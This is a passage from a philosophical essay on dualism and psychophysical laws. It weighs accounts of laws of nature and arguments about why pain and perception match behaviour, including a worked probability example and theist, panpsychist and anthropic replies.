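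The demand about method is harder to judge. Scientists could look for psychophysical laws by observation, as Broad said. But if Kleiner and Hartmann are right, dualists who accept closure have to choose among such laws by simplicity and by what each person knows from her own experience. Scientists prefer simple laws too, but they don't normally count evidence that only one person can have.

Naturalists disagree about what the natural world can include. Internet Infidels' *An Argument from Consciousness and Free Will* (2007) contrasts those who limit the world to what an ideal physical science would disclose with those who allow for more. Wayfarer's *Critical Review of 'Consciousness Denialism' by Galen Strawson* (2018) quotes a passage in which Strawson defines naturalism as the view that nothing supernatural exists. Since experience certainly exists, Strawson infers that it is wholly natural,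 and he treats physicalism as a further commitment. By his definition, psychophysical laws are natural if they exist at all, but the definition is so broad that meeting it shows little about them.

Fodor's *Headaches have themselves*, a 2007 review of a book by Strawson and his critics, suggests how such laws might fit into science. Strawson had argued that when one thing emerges from another, something about the second must account for the first. He could find nothing in unconscious matter that would account for experience, so he concluded that matter is conscious even at its most basic level. Fodor questioned the principle. Scientists explain laws about liquids by laws about molecules, and those by laws about atoms, but eventually they reach basic laws that have no explanation. Perhaps, he wrote, "not all basic laws are laws of physics", and one basic law is that certain arrangements of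 neurons yield a conscious subject. If Strawson calls that a miracle, he should say the same of every other basic law.

Fodor suggested only that some basic laws might not concern the smallest things. He admitted that this would be shocking, because the scientific world-view has always held that they all do. He is right that logic does not require this and that basic laws need no explanation. But Smart's objection was that a law about billions of neurons would be unlike any basic law scientists know, and Fodor's reply does not answer it.

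### What makes a regularity a law

On Lewis's account, the laws are the best summary of everything that happens. A true system of statements about the world's history can be short but leave out a great deal, or informative but long. The laws are the regularities that belong to the system with the best balance of simplicity and information.

Suppose that history contains a billion experiences of colour, spread evenly over a million shades. A system with only the laws of physics would leave them all out. Adding a list of a million pairings between brain states and shades would let the system derive them from the physical facts, with each entry covering a thousand experiences. The rule for colours with twelve numbers would cover all billion while adding very little complexity. An entry for a pairing that occurred only once would gain nothing, because stating the pairing takes as many words as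 reporting the single case. A short psychophysical rule would therefore easily qualify as a law, and a long list might qualify if its entries applied often enough. Lewis did not specify exactly how to weigh simplicity against information, so some cases have no clear answer.

This assumes that the system may contain words for experiences. Lewis restricted the vocabulary because otherwise anyone could make a system short by inventing words. If "F" applies to everything in worlds exactly like ours and to nothing else, then "everything is F" is very short and implies every truth about our world. Lewis therefore required the basic words to stand for what he called perfectly natural properties, which make things genuinely alike and determine all their other properties. He left it to physicists to find these properties, and gave mass, charge and spin as likely examples.

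Barry Loewer's *Laws and Natural Properties* shows that Lewis's account of laws does not exclude experience in principle. Lewis thought physicalism was true of our world but not of every possible world, and Loewer supposes that some of the others might contain souls among their basic entities. If dualists are right, some experiential properties are perfectly natural in our world, and its laws can mention them. Loewer prefers to drop Lewis's primitive distinction between natural and other properties and to select laws and basic properties together, as the best overall package. Experience would then belong to the basic vocabulary if including it improved the package. That depends on whether the package has to cover facts about experience, and dualists insist that it does.

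The physical side of the law causes more trouble. "Neuron" does not stand for a perfectly natural property, so a strict follower of Lewis would have to rewrite the law in terms of particles, which might make it enormously long. This is Schaffer's problem again, except that length now counts against the law without ruling it out. Loewer also points out that in quantum mechanics, two entangled electrons can have a joint state that their separate states do not determine, so physics already includes basic states of whole systems. This helps dualists a little, but physicists know of no such states that belong to brains in particular.

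In *Hard Problems, Interpretive Concepts, and Humean Laws*, Halpin uses Lewis's account of laws to argue against dualism. He begins with Chalmers's remark that consciousness and causal laws are almost the only facts that go beyond the particular physical facts. He then compares the zombie world with a "Hume-world", where everything happens as it does here but there are no laws. A Hume-world seems conceivable, but it is impossible on Lewis's account, because laws belong to the best summary of events and the same events have the same best summary. Halpin argues that in both cases the worlds appear to differ only because one can interpret the same events differently, and that consciousness belongs to the brain's interpretation of itself. However, people seem to be directly aware of their pains, whereas nobody is directly aware of a law. Halpin, like illusionists, still has to explain why it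 would seem to hurt when a brain merely interprets itself as being in pain.

A law in Lewis's sense also does not make anything happen. A dualist who wants something to keep brain states and experiences correlated will prefer an account in which laws govern events.

The philosopher David Armstrong took laws to be relations between universals, which are properties that many things can literally share. On his view, it is a law that Fs are Gs if being F necessitates being G, though it might not do so in another possible world. A psychophysical law would then relate a physical universal to an experiential one. Armstrong denied that every phrase stands for a universal, and "either arrangement 1 or arrangement 2" is one that he thought does not. His account therefore excludes a law whose physical side is a long list of alternatives, but it does not rule out universals of experience.

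The philosopher of physics Tim Maudlin takes laws as primitive, not analysable in terms of anything else, and thinks of the basic ones mainly as producing later states of the universe from earlier ones. A law of the form E = f(P) does not quite fit this pattern if the experience occurs at the same time as the brain state. A dualist could say that the experience follows a moment later, or add another kind of primitive law. Treating laws as primitive places no limit on their subject matter, which makes this view the easiest for a dualist to adopt, but for the same reason it provides no support for believing in psychophysical laws.

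### Making the laws more than ordinarily necessary

Other philosophers, called dispositional essentialists, derive laws from the natures of properties. They think that attracting positive charges is part of what it is to be negatively charged. Anything that failed to do so would not be negatively charged, so the law that opposite charges attract holds in every possible world. Their opponents have to accept that there could be a world exactly like ours except that charge and mass have exchanged all their causes and effects, which seems to be just our own world with two labels swapped.

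White (2018), in *Metaphysical Necessity Dualism*, extends the idea to experience. Perhaps certain physical properties, by their nature, produce pain when they occur together in certain ways. The psychophysical laws would then hold with metaphysical necessity, and zombies would be conceivable but impossible.

White uses this to explain how pain could cause a wince that already has a sufficient physical cause. If several marksmen regularly hit the same target at the same instant, the coincidence would need explaining, because each could have fired without the others. When a baseball breaks a window, the ball's left half would also have been enough to break it, but this is unsurprising because the ball cannot arrive without its left half. If the brain state likewise cannot occur without the pain, it is no coincidence that both cause the wince.

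This removes the coincidence but does not show that the pain does anything. White suggests that the pain makes the wince less fragile. A small change to the neurons might have prevented that exact brain state, but the person could still have been in pain through a slightly different one, and would still have winced. This is probably true, but the brain's wiring seems enough to explain it, since many similar patterns of firing lead to the same movement.

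White's view may not count as dualism, since it rules out zombies and so seems to meet Stoljar's condition for physicalism. White replies that dualists need only hold that experiences are distinct from anything physical and that physics cannot fully explain them, so they can accept that a brute necessity connects experiences to the physical. He adds that minds without bodies may still be possible, because his laws lead from brain states to experiences and not the other way around.

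White seems entitled to the name, but his view does not remove consciousness from the basic account of the world. It builds the psychophysical law into the properties that physicists study. If producing pain in certain arrangements is part of the nature of charge, a full account of that nature would have to mention pain. One can also conceive of a property that does everything physicists measure charge doing but never contributes to pain. If that property is possible, a world with it in place of charge would effectively be a zombie world.

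Kroedel (2019), in *Mental Causation by Counterfactual Dependence*, proposes something weaker. He thinks psychophysical laws could have failed, but less easily than the laws of physics, and he calls the view super-nomological dualism. Its purpose is to let a headache cause someone to reach for an aspirin. Kroedel holds that one event causes a later one if the later event would not have happened without it. To find out what would have happened without the headache, Lewis would consider the possible worlds that lack the headache and are otherwise most like ours. There are two main candidates:

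- In one world, a small breach of physical law prevents the brain state that goes with the headache. The headache is therefore missing too, and the hand stays still.
- In the other, the brain state occurs, but a breach of psychophysical law removes the headache. Everything physical happens as it does here, and the hand reaches for the aspirin.

By Lewis's usual standards, the world where the hand moves is closer to ours because its whole physical history matches ours, so the headache makes no difference to whether the hand moves. Kroedel changes the standards so that avoiding violations of psychophysical law matters most. The world where the hand stays still is then closer, and the headache counts as a cause.

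Zombie worlds are still possible on this view, though further from ours, so the view clearly differs from physicalism. Kroedel notes that the view is compatible with Lewis's account of laws but conflicts with Armstrong's, in which a single relation of necessitation makes all laws equally strong.

An obvious objection is that Kroedel has no reason to rank the laws this way except to get the result he wants. He answers that astrophysicists accept dark matter to save their theory of gravity, so dualists may make an assumption to save mental causation. He also suggests that people may find it easier to imagine electricity without magnetism than a body without its mind. White thinks the first reply would permit dogmatism, and points out that many people find zombies easier to imagine than an apple that absorbs a poodle. White's position is stronger, because astrophysicists can test for dark matter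 in several independent ways and there is no comparable test of the ranking.

The ranking also seems to let too many things count as causes. Suppose someone decided that the link between the current in a machine and Lewis's "power on" light could fail less easily than any other link. Then in the nearest world where the light is off, there is no current either, and the motor stops. Most people would still deny that the light was driving the motor.

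### Why pain goes with harm

If the psychophysical laws could have been different, their fit with our needs is surprising. William James raised this point in 1890 against the view that experiences have no effects. Injuries usually hurt, and things that keep us alive are often pleasant. James argued that if pleasure and pain had no effects, natural selection could not have produced this pattern, and burning might as well have felt delightful and breathing agonising. He concluded that feelings influence behaviour.

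In *Psychophysical Harmony*, Cutter and Crummett argue that this conclusion does not solve the problem. Natural selection favours creatures that avoid injury. If pain makes creatures withdraw, selection will favour those that feel pain when injured. But if the laws had made pleasure cause withdrawal, selection would have favoured creatures that felt pleasure when injured, and those creatures would have avoided injury too. So even if experience acts on matter, evolution explains why creatures avoid harm, but the laws have to explain why avoidance goes with pain rather than pleasure.

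The same question arises about perception. When someone reaches to grasp a ball, she usually has an experience of something round, which gives her a reason to shape her hand as she does. Under different laws, she might have had an experience of a triangle or of random static while her hand moved in exactly the same way. Cutter and Crummett use the term "normative harmony" for cases like the actual one, where an experience provides a reason for the behaviour that goes with it.

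They also describe semantic harmony, in which experiences make people's statements about them true. For example, people say that the experience of red resembles that of orange more than that of green, and it does. Some of this harmony is unsurprising, because if everyone's red and green experiences had been exchanged, "looks red" would have meant the other experience, and "this looks red" would still have been true. But if all brain states had produced the experience of the same buzzing noise, the statement about similarity would have been false.

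An example from Cutter and Crummett raises a problem for the epiphenomenalist's comparison between judgements about pain and a barometer, which relied on a common cause. They imagine two machines that print words and make sounds. One always crunches before printing "HIGH" and buzzes softly before printing "LOUD". The other makes a high sound before "HIGH" and a loud one before "LOUD". A common mechanism inside each machine would explain why its words and sounds go together, but not why the second machine's words describe its sounds. Similarly, the epiphenomenalist can explain why reports are correlated with experiences, but needs something more to explain why so many of the reports are true.

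One might avoid part of the puzzle by denying that pain is bad in itself. If pain is bad only because people try to avoid it, whatever experience had accompanied avoidance would have been the bad one. Cutter and Crummett reply by imagining a mind that has no body but feels exactly what a torture victim feels. It cannot flinch or run away, yet its experience seems just as bad. This reply is convincing about torture, but it leaves room for the view that an experience is bad because the person dislikes it. If dislike is itself a feeling, however, the question becomes why that feeling goes with avoidance.

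### How surprising the match is

Cutter and Crummett think the great majority of conceivable psychophysical laws would have produced mismatches. The improbability of the actual match depends on how probable one takes each of the possible laws to be.

Suppose there are ten physical states, five that lead a creature to avoid something and five that lead it to seek something. Each state comes with a pleasant or an unpleasant experience, and the match is complete if all five avoidance states come with unpleasant experiences and all five seeking states come with pleasant ones. If a separate law fixes the experience for each state, and pleasant and unpleasant are equally likely, the probability of a complete match is (½)<sup>10</sup>, or 1 in 1,024.

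Now suppose a single law covers all ten states: pleasantness = s × (tendency to seek), where avoidance counts as a negative tendency and s is either +1 or −1. If s is +1, everything matches, and if it is −1, everything is reversed. The probability of a complete match is now ½.

Someone who is unsure which kind of law to expect should combine the two figures. If she gives the single law a probability of 10%, the probability of a match is 0.1 × ½ + 0.9 × 1/1,024, or about 5%. The last column below shows the largest factor by which the match could favour the hypothesis of a designer, assuming a designer would certainly produce it.

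| Probability of a single law | Probability of a complete match | Largest factor in favour of design |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.1% | 1,024 |
| 10% | 5% | 20 |
| 100% | 50% | 2 |

Even a modest expectation that the laws are simple therefore makes the match much less remarkable. A dualist who hopes for a few short laws has less to explain than one who accepts a long list of them.

But the example favors the single law, because its formula already includes the tendency to seek. A short law might instead have tied pleasantness to the brain's temperature or to the number of active neurons. If the law could have used any of 20 equally likely quantities, and only one of them tracked seeking and avoidance, the probability of a match would fall from 1/2 to 1/40. Real experiences also differ in many more ways than pleasantness. Cutter and Crummett add that the simplest law might pair every physical state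 with the same experience of a buzzing noise. Nobody knows how to count or weigh these alternatives, so claims that the match is astronomically improbable are no better supported than claims that it is unremarkable.

Some philosophers may doubt that basic laws have probabilities, since no random process selected them. Cutter and Saad discuss the same doubt about a related puzzle in *The Problem of Nomological Harmony* (2024). They take the probabilities to measure how strongly evidence supports a hypothesis, not physical chance. They also argue that coincidences at the start of the universe can count against a theory even without exact probabilities. For example, the world might have begun 100 years ago with many false records of the Napoleonic Wars that happen to agree with one another. It is reasonable to reject this hypothesis because it leaves the agreement unexplained, although no one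 can calculate its probability.

Cutter and Saad's own puzzle is why laws apply to anything. The rules of Monopoly don't apply to a position on a Go board. Similarly, a universe might have contained charged particles but only laws about some other property, and then nothing would ever have happened. They sort the possible answers into four kinds: the match between laws and states has no explanation; there are a vast number of universes, and laws and states match in some of them; a third thing, such as God, brings laws and states together; or one of the two explains the other. Dispositional essentialism and Lewis's account both suggest answers of the last kind. If laws follow from the natures of the properties that things have, or summarise what those things do, it is no surprise that they apply. Cutter and Saad still think that versions of the puzzle arise even for accounts on which laws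 don't govern events.

Schmid's *The Problem of Psychonomic Harmony* (2026) combines this puzzle with the one about pain and harm. Schmid asks why the psychophysical laws match the states of the universe well enough for there to be any experiences. A law might, for example, have assigned experiences only to an arrangement of particles that never occurs. Schmid finds that the answers to the earlier puzzles can be adapted, but several of them face new difficulties.

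Schmid's puzzle remains even though no conscious being would be here to ask about it if the laws had produced no experiences. The philosopher John Leslie gave an example that shows why. If 50 sharpshooters fire at a prisoner and he survives, he could not have observed any other outcome, but he still has good reason to wonder whether they missed on purpose. The puzzle is less worrying, though, for a dualist who expects a simple law with a wide range, since a law that covers many kinds of physical state is likely to apply to something.

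### Who has to explain the match

Theists can explain harmony by saying that God wanted creatures who could act for good reasons and know something about themselves. Adams argued for God from the complexity of the psychophysical laws, but Cutter and Crummett argue from the value of what the laws produce, so they can allow that the laws are simple. In their illustration, harmony is 50 times as likely if God exists, and theism starts out a tenth as probable as atheism. After taking harmony into account, theism is 50 × 1/10 = 5 times as probable as atheism. With the factor of 2 from the single law above, theism would be a fifth as probable as atheism.

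Pautz considers normative harmony a deeply troubling problem, but this answer does not persuade him. He asks why we should not infer a God who loves cheese, given how much cheese there is, or a God who loves suffering. Cutter and Crummett reply that a God who knows what is valuable would have a reason to produce it, whereas a love of cheese alone would be arbitrary. This answers the cheese example well, but suffering is a more serious objection, since the laws that make pain a useful warning also make it hurt when the victim can do nothing about it. Cutter and Crummett accept that suffering may count against theism, but think harmony could outweigh it.

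An atheist could instead build the harmony into a basic law. Saad suggested in 2019 that experiences might cause the physical responses most appropriate to them, within certain limits. Cutter and Crummett point out that a law could also run the other way, so that each brain state produces the experience that best justifies what the brain state does. Such a law would be short, would guarantee a match, and would not require experience to affect matter.

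But the law would mention reasons as well as experiences, which conflicts with another idea many people include in naturalism, that the universe has no built-in tendency toward what is good or reasonable. Chalmers's original laws are compatible with that idea. A dualist who adopted a law about reasons to explain harmony would depart much further from the usual scientific picture than one who only added experience to the list of basic properties.

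Panpsychists have a different reply, because they think most experiences belong to things that are not alive, and there is no reason to expect those experiences to match anything. Harmony in animals might then be like someone winning a lottery with millions of players, which is less surprising than a win by the only player. In the example with ten states, a million sets of independent pairings would contain about 977 complete matches by chance. Some matches are therefore likely, but this doesn't explain why the matching sets belong to animals. Even if electrons have feelings, panpsychists still need principles that lead from those feelings to ours, and we can conceive of principles that would have made injuries pleasant.

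Gómez-Torrente (2023), in *Consciousness, psychophysical harmony, and anthropic reasoning*, tries to explain why our experiences are the ones that match. He argues that only creatures whose experiences seem to fit the world could take scientific or philosophical inquiry seriously. If a great many possible worlds with different psychophysical laws really exist, inquirers should therefore expect to find themselves in one that seems harmonious. This explanation requires belief in an enormous number of worlds, and it accounts for harmony in perception better than harmony between pain and harm. Cutter and Crummett point out that a being whose pleasures and pains were exchanged could still be a conscious observer. Such a being might see the world accurately and take science seriously despite having a miserable life.

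Cutter and Crummett think that a physicalist should find harmony as surprising as a dualist does. They accept that if pain is the brain state that makes people avoid things, this identity explains why pain goes with avoidance. But they say that physicalism in general implies only that pain is some physical or functional state. For all anyone could tell before looking at the evidence, pain might have been the state that makes people seek things, and they see no reason to have expected the harmonious identity instead.

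They add an analogy about a visitor to an island of huge boulders. She is fairly sure that nobody could move the boulders, but she finds them standing in a neat circle, so she should suspect that somebody moved them. Similarly, they argue, harmony should make physicalists less confident that the link between brain and experience is an identity that not even God could change.

This has some force against physicalists who accept that nobody can derive the identity, but it applies more directly to those who rely on grounding. Schaffer's principle for three fibres is M = P₁ + P₂ + P₃, but one can just as easily conceive of M = 15 − (P₁ + P₂ + P₃), under which more activity would mean less pain. Calling the actual principle necessary does not explain why it is the convenient one. White's necessary laws have the same weakness, because the alternatives remain conceivable even if they are impossible.

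Physicalists who, like Lewis, define pain by its causes and effects avoid the question. Under that definition, a state that made people seek injuries could not have been pain. Illusionists avoid it too, at least for felt qualities, because they deny that anyone has them. Cutter and Crummett set such views aside by assuming that we can at least conceive of experiences varying while the physical facts stay the same.
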